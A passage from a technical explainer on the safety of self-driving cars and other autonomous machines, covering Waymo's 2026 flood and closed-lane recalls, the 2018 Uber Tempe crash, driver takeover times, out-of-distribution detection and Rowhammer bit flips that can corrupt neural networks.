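| Functional insufficiency | The software slows the car for water but has no rule that makes it stop |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car drives into the water |
| Hazard | The car loses its grip on the road |
| Harm | Passengers get hurt, if the water is dangerous enough and nobody regains control |

Like a dormant fault, a functional insufficiency has no effect until certain conditions trigger it. These conditions can build up gradually, for example when rain shortens the cameras' range, dusk shortens it further and a drain then overflows.

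A weakness in one component immediately causes what ISO calls an output insufficiency, such as a camera program's labeling a flooded lane as dry. ISO calls the weakness "single-point" if it is enough by itself to make the car behave hazardously. It is "multiple-point" if the car drives into the water only because the lidar software misses the water too. Adding a second sensor can turn a single-point weakness into a multiple-point one.

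The standard sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: light rain on a road the car has often driven | Area 2: a flooded lane, once engineers know the car drives into it |
| Unknown | Area 4: a street parade the car would handle well, though nobody has checked | Area 3: an arrangement of cones the car would drive through, though nobody has found out |

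Engineers aim to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. When they discover a hazardous scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2. They can then move it to area 1 by improving the car, or keep the car away from such scenarios. Nobody can list the contents of area 3, so engineers must estimate its size indirectly.

A scenario can be unknown even when all its parts are familiar. Engineers know about floods, fast roads and sudden storms, but they can't predict from that alone how a particular car will react to all three together.

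### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be impassable but continued at reduced speed, according to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept it into a creek, The Next Web reported. Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its vehicles equipped for driverless operation.

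The car had detected the water, so better sensors alone would not have solved the problem. The software apparently had no rule that made the car stop for water on a fast road, which looks like what ISO calls an insufficiency of specification.

Waymo restricted its service on the day of the incident, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. A month later, on 20 May, another empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. The Next Web reports that the flooding began before the National Weather Service issued its flash flood alert, so a restriction that depended on official alerts would have come too late.

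Claims Journal (2026) reported that Waymo had paused its service in Atlanta, as it had in San Antonio in late April, where the pause was still in effect. The pause eventually covered five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. NHTSA (2026) noted in its May letter acknowledging the recall that the final remedy was still under development.

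A passenger in Atlanta told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that her Waymo taxi got stuck in a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road. If her account is right, the car's attempt to reach a minimal risk condition put it in the same danger it was trying to avoid. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how its cars would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast can predict.

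### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also drove into roadworks. The company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) lists six events in Phoenix that April in which cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. It doesn't say how many cars each problem affected. The two problems need different repairs, because training on more images of cones may help software that doesn't recognise roadworks, but not software that recognises them and still rates the closed lane as safer.

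Waymo stopped freeway driving and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. New software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. The company also improved its advance information about planned roadworks and made it easier for remote staff to help. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June.

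The problem returned in the autumn. Recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the state cited three cars that had entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another incident involving highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic.

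Waymo suspended its freeway service nationwide and filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. No collisions or injuries had occurred, and the company was still working on a permanent remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The June update didn't eliminate the hazard, as there were 11 incidents in autumn, compared with 13 in April and May. Without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, nobody can tell whether it lowered the rate. NHTSA had a similar doubt about an earlier Waymo update meant to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. It opened an inquiry because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

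By November, closed lanes had been a known hazard for months. Finding a hazard can therefore be easier than fixing it. Cones, signs, barriers and police cars can close a lane in many ways, and a fix that works for one arrangement may fail for another.

### Staying inside the operational design domain

While engineers look for a permanent repair, they can narrow the operational design domain, as Waymo did by keeping its cars off freeways. To enforce the limits, they must express them as conditions the machine can check, such as a maximum rainfall, a minimum visibility and a list of permitted roads. The machine checks these against maps, weather reports and its own sensor readings before and during each trip.

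It also needs enough time to react. Suppose a car travelling at speed v takes t seconds to react and then slows down at a rate a. Its stopping distance is:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance d is about 58 metres. At 65 mph it is about 135 metres. A car that can recognise deep water only within 40 metres can stop in time on a slow street, but not at either of these speeds. Deep water is hard to recognise because a smooth surface reflects much of a lidar's light away from the sensor, and the resulting gap in the data can have other causes.

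Some limits are hard to check directly. A car can't measure the depth of the water around the next corner, so it relies on substitutes such as rainfall and past floods. Strict limits based on these substitutes stop the service on many days when the roads are passable, and loose ones miss floods.

Leaving the domain can itself be dangerous. A car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind, and a power cut can make many cars stop at once. The software therefore has to check the safety of its planned stopping place as carefully as it checks the road ahead.

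### Training on varied and corrupted data

Developers can also widen the range of conditions that a machine handles well. They collect images at night, in snow and in other cities, and alter existing images to imitate conditions they have too few examples of. A common formula for adding fog to a picture is:

I = Jt + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Here J is the original brightness of a pixel, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object, and β describes how dense the fog is. The value t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.

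With a visibility of 100 metres, the fog's attenuation coefficient β is about 0.03 per metre. At 50 metres, the fraction of light that gets through, t, is about 0.22. A dark car with a brightness of 0.2 in front of fog with a brightness of 0.8 therefore appears with a brightness of 0.2 × 0.22 + 0.8 × 0.78, or about 0.67. Its contrast with the fog falls from 0.6 to about 0.13. A network trained on such pictures learns to detect cars from much fainter outlines.

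The benefit may not extend to other conditions. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on one kind of image noise could outperform people on that kind but did very poorly on another that looked similar to the human eye. The fog formula also omits drops on the lens, spray from lorries and the way other drivers change their behaviour in bad weather.

Recent benchmarks measure how much performance falls when conditions change:

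- *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), by Senyu Fei and colleagues, tested models that control a simulated robot arm. Modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting position reduced success from 95% to below 30%. The benchmark also varied lighting, backgrounds, sensor noise, object layout and the wording of the task. New wording made little difference, and further tests suggested that the models tended to ignore the instructions.
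- *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), by Xueyang Zhou and colleagues, changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. Models that had succeeded in over 90% of the original tasks fell to 0%.
- *RoboBEV*, which Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues published in its extended form in 2025, tested 33 models that build a view of a car's surroundings from its cameras. It covered darkness, fog, snow, blur and failed cameras. Models that did better on clean images also tended to cope better with damaged ones.
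- *DriveBench* (2025), also led by Xie, put questions about driving scenes to 12 vision-language models. When images were damaged or missing, the models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or hints in the question.

The robot results suggest that the models had largely memorised movements that worked in one arrangement. A high score on a standard test may therefore be weak evidence of how well a robot will do after somebody moves the camera. The *DriveBench* result shows that a tester who checks only whether an answer sounds reasonable could miss that the model isn't using the image. All four benchmarks tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

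Simulation lets developers vary whole scenes instead of single images. They can turn one recorded lane closure into thousands of versions with different cone spacing, light and traffic, without putting road workers at risk. But somebody has to think of the closure first, or a search program has to find it among the scenes the simulator can produce.

### Uncertainty estimates

A machine that can tell when it is unsure has a chance to slow down before it makes a mistake. One method, called an ensemble, trains several networks from different random starting points and compares their answers. Suppose five networks estimate the probability that the road ahead is passable:

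| Scene | Five estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Distant road in dim light | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Flooded underpass | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.6 |

The averages are the same, but probably for different reasons. In dim light, the networks' predictions are all similarly uncertain, which suggests that the image doesn't contain enough information and the car needs a better view. At the underpass, their predictions differ, which suggests that the scene is unlike their training data. In that case, more training on floods would help.

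Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence that an input is familiar than disagreement is that it is unfamiliar. Networks trained on the same images can fail on the same inputs, much as independently written programs can share mistakes. Running five networks also takes about five times as much computing as running one.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector tries to recognise unfamiliar inputs directly. The obvious approach is to check the network's confidence in its answer, but this can fail. A classifier usually gives each possible answer a raw score z and converts the scores into probabilities. For three possible answers, the probability of the first is:

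p₁ = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃))

This calculation depends only on the differences between the scores, so it discards their overall level. In 2020, Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed a detector that uses the level instead:

S = ln(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃))

Networks tend to produce lower scores for objects unlike those in their training data. For the answers "car", "pedestrian" and "cone", the two measures might come out like this:

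| Object | Raw scores | Probability of "car" | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 9, 2, 1 | 99.9% | 9.0 |
| Overturned boat on the road | 3, −4, −5 | 99.9% | 3.0 |

The network is equally confident in both cases, but a detector that raises an alarm when S falls below 5 would catch the boat.

Real scores overlap, so any threshold will miss some unfamiliar scenes and raise false alarms on familiar ones. Suppose a car checks one scene every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, and one scene in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar. That is about one every 28 hours. If the detector catches a share c of unfamiliar scenes, raises false alarms on a share f of familiar ones, and a share q of all scenes is unfamiliar, the share of alarms that are genuine is:

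cq / (cq + f(1 − q))

With c = 0.95 and q = 0.0001, the results are:

| False alarm rate per familiar scene | False alarms in 28 hours | Genuine share of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 49% |

In a laboratory test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar scenes, about 99% of the alarms from the detector in the first row would be genuine, but on the road more than 99% would be false. If every alarm led to a call for remote help, a fleet of 4,000 cars would make about 14,400 unnecessary calls an hour.

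Waiting for several alarms in a row helps less than it does with sensor noise, because a familiar scene that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another a moment later. A better option is to match the response to the consequences of being wrong. A single alarm might make the car slow down slightly and leave more room, while stopping would require further evidence, such as a disagreement between lidar and camera.

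Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that, without assumptions about what unfamiliar inputs look like, no training method can guarantee a good detector. In practice, inputs that closely resemble the training data are the hardest to detect.

An unfamiliar scene can also be harmless. For example, a car can treat a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume like any other pedestrian. The floodwater that the Waymo car met in April was dangerous, but the car had already detected it, so an alarm about an unfamiliar scene would have helped only if the software had responded by stopping.

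### Why test miles run out

ISO lets a carmaker derive an acceptable level of risk from traffic statistics and then set a validation target, such as a number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. The target becomes very large for rare events, for the same reason that testing can't confirm very low software failure rates.

Suppose dangerous events occur at random at an average rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is:

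P(no event) = e^(−λn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which an uneventful test would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so the bound is:

λ ≈ 3/n

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, applied this to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death (2.996 / 0.0000000109). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years.

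A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Strictly, every software update creates a new system, and the count restarts at zero, although most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. Miles driven in dry Phoenix provide little evidence about how the car would handle floods in Atlanta.

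Fixing each hazard found during testing may not reduce the risk much. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, argues that much of the risk could come from a very large number of very rare hazards. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of hazard, each occurring once in 100 million miles. In a test of 10 million miles, engineers would find about 95 of them. If they fixed all 95 perfectly, the total rate would fall only from one event per 100,000 miles to one per 110,500.

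Engineers can use test records to estimate how much remains undiscovered. A method by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. In this example, the test would produce about 100 events, and about 90 kinds would appear only once, so the estimated chance is about 90%. If most events were repeats, area 3 would probably be much smaller. The estimate also depends on how finely engineers distinguish kinds of events.

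### Other kinds of evidence

**Scenario-based testing** creates rare events instead of waiting for them to occur. If a car meets a flooded lane once per million miles and fails in 20 of 1,000 simulated floods, its estimated rate of flood failures is one per 50 million miles. Road testing would take that many miles, on average, to produce a single such failure.

This estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulator and of the assumed flood frequency. In a city with five times as many floods, the risk is five times as high. Even 1,000 simulated floods without a failure would leave an upper bound of 3/1,000, or 0.3%, on the probability of failure per flood. The method covers only scenarios included in the simulation, so it is much more useful for area 2 than for area 3.

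**Proxy events** are less serious events that happen more often, such as hard braking, near misses and minor crashes. Kalra and Paddock counted 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. At that rate, 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a self-driving car does no worse than human drivers. But a low injury rate is evidence of a low death rate only if the two are related in the same way for these cars as for people, and the cars may have different kinds of accidents.

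Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, yet the same cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes. Both can be true because a car can enter a closed lane many times before it meets a worker there. Lane incursions can therefore reveal a hazard before it causes the harm that crash statistics measure.

**Monitoring after release** covers far more miles than any test fleet, and it revealed the events that led to Waymo's recalls. The company could also restrict all its cars on the day of the first flood, which nobody could do with millions of human drivers. But passengers, road workers and other drivers are exposed to a hazard before the company learns of it.

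Monitoring can also show whether a repair works, but the rule of three applies here too. Suppose cars entered closed lanes once per million freeway miles before an update. Three million miles without an incident would show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen, and 30 million would show that it has fallen by at least nine-tenths. In the meantime, the company can reduce the danger by releasing the update in stages or by starting on roads without planned construction, though those roads provide weaker evidence about how well the update handles closures.

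## Unexpected behaviour by operators, passengers and other people

Unlike traffic cones, people keep moving and changing their minds while a machine responds to them, so Bagchi and colleagues count them as a source of unexpected inputs. Many machines also rely on a person to step in when something goes wrong, so an operator can be a source of perturbations as well as a defence against them.

### Mistakes, misuse, abuse and attacks

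| Person | Example | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor who is inattentive or confused about the mode | A driver thinks the car is steering, but the function is off | Mistake or foreseeable misuse |
| User who misuses a feature | A passenger unbuckles the seat belt while the car drives itself | Foreseeable misuse, or abuse if the user deliberately defeats a safeguard |
| Bystander whom the software did not predict | A pedestrian crosses far from a crossing | Mistake or everyday rule-breaking |
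| Person who obstructs the machine on purpose | A protester puts a cone on a robotaxi | Abuse or attack, depending on intent |

ISO defines misuse as usage "in a way not intended by the manufacturer or the service provider" and notes that it can come from overconfidence in the system. A driver who forgets to watch the road is misusing the car, while one who deliberately hangs a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand is abusing it.

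Mode confusion happens when a person is mistaken about which mode a machine is in. A confusing display can cause this mistake. In 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in which "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper descent. Airbus later changed the display to show all four digits of the descent rate.

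### How long people take to regain control

At Level 2 of SAE's scale of driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film until the car signals them to take over. At Level 4, the car can reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

A Level 3 car that nears its limits issues a takeover request, usually a sound, a vibration or a message on a display. The driver must notice the request, understand the traffic, choose a response, and move their hands and feet to the controls. The takeover time runs from the request to the first deliberate input, such as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees. The time budget is how long the driver has before the car reaches its limit.

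*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all done in simulators. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over earlier in the experiment, and when the request included sound or vibration. They were slower when they held a device or looked at something other than the road. Age had no consistent effect.

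*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across those studies, with averages for individual experiments ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it probably reflects how long people chose to wait, not how long they needed. Liang and colleagues also calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had recorded in real cars.

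Drivers can take several seconds to regain control of the car after their first input. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk during Conditionally Automated Driving* (2022), drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The slowest took 21.2 seconds to regain control after pressing the button.

At 30 metres per second (67 mph), the distance a car covers is 30 times the number of seconds:

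| Measured time | Seconds | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover in real cars | 1.14 | 34 m |
| Average takeover, mostly in simulators | 2.72 | 82 m |
| Average until the driver has regained control | 7.01 | 210 m |

If the driver then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, stopping takes another 30²/(2 × 4) = 112 metres. Including the distance covered during the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, the total is about 194 metres. A car that alerts the driver only when it detects an obstacle 150 metres ahead therefore leaves an average driver too little distance to stop.

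Averages also hide slow drivers. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction in level 3 automated vehicles* reports about 300 takeovers with a mean of 3.98 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.85 seconds and a maximum of 16.3 seconds. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for skewed data, the share of drivers who miss the deadline is:

| Time budget | Drivers who are too slow |
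|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 41% |
| 7 seconds | 6.7% |
| 10 seconds | 1.1% |
| 15 seconds | 0.06% |

Even this may be optimistic, because the model predicts a time of 16.3 seconds only about once in 3,000 takeovers.

*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* found that drivers with less time to take over from the automated system reacted faster but handled the car more harshly. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. If the request comes very early, however, drivers may dismiss it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer, which would require it to estimate accurately how distracted the driver is.

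In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios in Real-Vehicle Testing*, two cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before they left their lane, leaving drivers almost no time to respond. At Level 2, there may be no request at all. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that drivers initiate many interventions themselves, so in those cases researchers have no request from which to measure the delay.

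The studies are also biased towards alert drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that participants know they are in an experiment. An ordinary driver may have gone months without needing to take over.

### Why long supervision makes people slower

People are poor at watching for rare events. In experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, participants watched a pointer move around a dial and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour.

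Trust adds to the problem because each uneventful trip makes looking away seem safe to the supervisor, and most of the time it is. Suppose a car needs help once every 10,000 miles. A supervisor who works 40 hours a week at an average of 25 mph would have to intervene about once in ten weeks. If the car becomes ten times as reliable, the supervisor would intervene about once in two years and get even less practice. The improved car is still safer overall unless the supervisor's response gets ten times worse, but safety improves by less than the car's reliability does.

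### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo that drove itself under the supervision of an operator in the driver's seat. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, while travelling at 44 mph. These are the main steps in the NTSB's reconstruction:

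| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; holds back braking for one second |
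| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. Each time the software changed her classification, it also discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. A few successive positions would have been enough to show that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane, however the software classified her.

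Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software used the second to check the hazard while the operator had a chance to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

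Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three.

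The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Earlier in the trip, she had taken control within three seconds when the system announced that it was switching off, but the alert in the crash came only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

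The NTSB identified the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to counter automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings, and it had removed the second operator from each car.

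Herzberg's illegal crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed to the crash. Drugs may have impaired her judgement. But designers could have foreseen that people would cross there. A brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a path, although signs directed pedestrians to the pedestrian crossing. On one day that June, the city counted 66 pedestrians along that stretch, though a nearby concert probably raised the number.

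Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, the Daily Herald reported. That would have been early enough, since the car was still 74 metres away at 3.9 seconds and needed about 42 metres to stop within its braking limits. The claim comes from Uber's own analysis of a crash whose details it already knew, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians.

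### Police hand signals

In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over closed freeway lanes and filed a second recall for the whole fleet because the cars might not stay stopped when a police officer directed traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. The recall covers software older than a 17 September update, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

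The cars recognised the signal and stopped, but had difficulty determining how long the order lasted. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar problem a year earlier, when Waymo's cars stopped for school buses but set off again while the buses' red lights were still flashing.

An officer may walk away without cancelling an order to stop, and a car that waits indefinitely will block the junction. The car could store the order, much as some cars store a road sign after passing it, but it also needs other evidence that the order has ended, such as working traffic lights and several other cars moving off. If the evidence conflicts, the car can request help from remote staff.

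In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan (2026) asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. A cautious robotaxi would obey almost anyone who signals "stop", but would obey "go" only if the person appears to have authority and the way is clear. This limits the harm an impostor can do, although anyone could still hold up the car.

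### Deliberate obstruction

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. In two of them, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stopped car.

A self-driving car can't distinguish a pedestrian who steps into the road to annoy its passengers from one who hasn't noticed the car, because both make the same movement, so it has to brake for both. Adam Millard-Ball, who studies urban planning, argued in 2018 that pedestrians would cross more freely once they knew that self-driving cars would always give way. Making the cars more aggressive to remove this weakness would endanger people who mean no harm.

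The remedies therefore begin after the car has stopped. It can keep its doors locked to people outside, record what happens, and connect the passengers to remote staff, who can call the police or send someone to remove a cone. It may also reverse away if the space behind it is clear. Passengers still need to be able to get out in case there is a fire in the car.

### Defences against human error

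**Driver monitoring** uses a camera to check where the driver is looking and sounds an alarm if the driver looks away for too long. With a two-second limit, it would have alerted the Uber operator four seconds before the impact. If she had again needed three seconds to respond, she could not have stopped in time, but hard braking would have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph. The alarm would also have sounded at least seven times in the preceding three minutes, giving Uber a reason to end the trip.

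A driver-monitoring camera can't detect whether a driver who faces the road is paying attention, and it can fail like any other sensor. In an example from ISO, harm occurs only if the car steers wrongly while the driver is inattentive and the camera misses the inattention. Suppose the car makes a dangerous steering error once in 1,000 hours, the driver is inattentive 10% of the time, and the camera misses 5% of inattention. If these are independent, all three coincide once in 200,000 hours. They may not be independent, because low sun can dazzle both the road camera and the driver-monitoring camera.

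Limits on commands prevent some mistakes. Uber's operators could switch on the self-driving system only on routes the company had mapped, but they had to judge themselves whether the weather was suitable. A drone's software can likewise block a command to cut power to the motors in flight. However, a limit that relies on a faulty sensor may block an urgently needed command, so designers may have to include a protected override.

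Clear mode displays show people what the machine is doing and what they need to do. To switch on Uber's system, the operator had to pull up a knob and press a button, but any steering or braking switched it off. This makes it easy to take control quickly, but a driver who nudges the wheel by accident may not realise that the car has stopped steering itself. A distinctive sound at every change of mode helps, especially if the driver is looking elsewhere.

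Prediction software can better account for people who break rules if it keeps tracking an object's movement when the object's classification changes, as Uber's did after the crash, and considers several possible paths instead of only the lawful one. The car can slow down when someone near the kerb is moving towards the road. If it treated every pedestrian as about to step out, it would have to drive very slowly through a city.

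Designers can make their assumptions about people explicit by specifying the behaviour they expect. For example, they might specify that an adult can enter the road anywhere at up to 2 metres per second. At that speed, a person 4 metres from the car's path reaches it in two seconds, and testers can check whether the car leaves enough room. A runner will exceed the limit, but the software can detect this and respond more cautiously.

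Remote assistance is most useful once a car has stopped, because a remote employee needs time to understand the scene and the video arrives with a delay. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 6 metres during a 0.2-second delay. Many simultaneous requests can also overwhelm the staff.

### Whether a human fallback only shifts the risk

Critics object that a human fallback lets a company leave the hardest moments to a person badly placed to handle them and then blame that person for failing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for Herzberg's death. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

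One reply is that supervisors prevent accidents, and a car under development would be more dangerous without one. The NTSB's finding about an attentive operator supports this. Another reply is that responsibility can be shared, as it was in the NTSB's list of causes. Uber responded to the crash by putting a second operator back in its cars and monitoring operators' attention in real time.

These replies are convincing only if the person has a realistic chance to act. A Level 3 car that gives ten seconds' warning and stops by itself if nobody responds uses the driver as an additional defence, but a car that gives a fifth of a second's warning effectively has no fallback, even if the manual requires the driver to be ready at all times. Removing the driver avoids this problem, but the company must then make the car handle every such situation safely, including an officer who disappears behind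 a lorry.

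## Telling faults, attacks and unfamiliar inputs apart during operation

Suppose a delivery drone's calculated position jumps 15 metres to the east in a tenth of a second. The drone can't have moved that fast, so the position must be wrong. A satellite signal may have bounced off a building, somebody may be spoofing the receiver, a particle may have flipped a bit in memory, or a bug may have mixed up two coordinates. The flight software could get the same wrong number in every case. A residual test can detect the error but can't identify its cause. Bulusu notes that attacks on sensors often look just like disturbances from the surroundings.

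### When the cause matters

For the first few seconds, the cause may not matter, because the drone can disregard the jump and rely on its inertial sensors. After that, the right response depends on what went wrong:

| Cause | What a second sensor of the same type does | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Failed sensor | Probably works | Switch to the second sensor |
| Attacked sensor | May be under the same attack | Use a different kind of sensor, or leave the area |
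| Unfamiliar scene | Works, but so does the first | Slow down, stop or ask for help, since there is nothing to replace |

If a drone mistakes spoofing for a broken receiver, it will switch to its spare, which reports the same false position and so appears to confirm it. The opposite mistake, treating a broken receiver as an attack, may lead the drone to land in a field even though it has a working spare. Roy and Dey (2023) warn in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* that such misclassifications can lead to the wrong remedy and eventually to severe disruption.

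### Bit flips from radiation and from Rowhammer

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed closely together. The charges leak, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. If a program reads one row many times between refreshes, the neighbouring rows can lose enough charge for some of their bits to flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets an attacker's program change data it has no permission to write.

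The flipped bit looks the same as one flipped by radiation, but an attacker can look for weak spots in the memory and try to get important data stored there. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first bits flipped this way on a separate graphics card. The attack produced only eight flips, on an Nvidia card with its error correction off, but a single flip was enough to degrade an image-recognition network. Across five networks, accuracy fell by 56% to 80%. Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system* describes one drop from 80% accuracy to 0.1%.

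As in the earlier fault-injection example, the damaging flips hit the highest exponent bit of a weight. In the 16-bit format used here, flipping that bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. Only one of the weight's 16 bits is in that position, so a random flip from radiation usually does much less harm.

Error correction stopped these early attacks. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then reported 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards, compared with 16 per gigabyte a year earlier. The cards' error correction repairs one flipped bit in each group of 16 bytes and detects two, but three can make it produce wrong data without raising an alarm. With the correction off, 387 groups had two flipped bits and two groups had three. With it on, one card had about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each error disabled the card until it was reset.

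The number of double flips is a useful clue. If n flips land at random in a memory with W groups, the expected number of groups with two flips is about:

n² / (2W)

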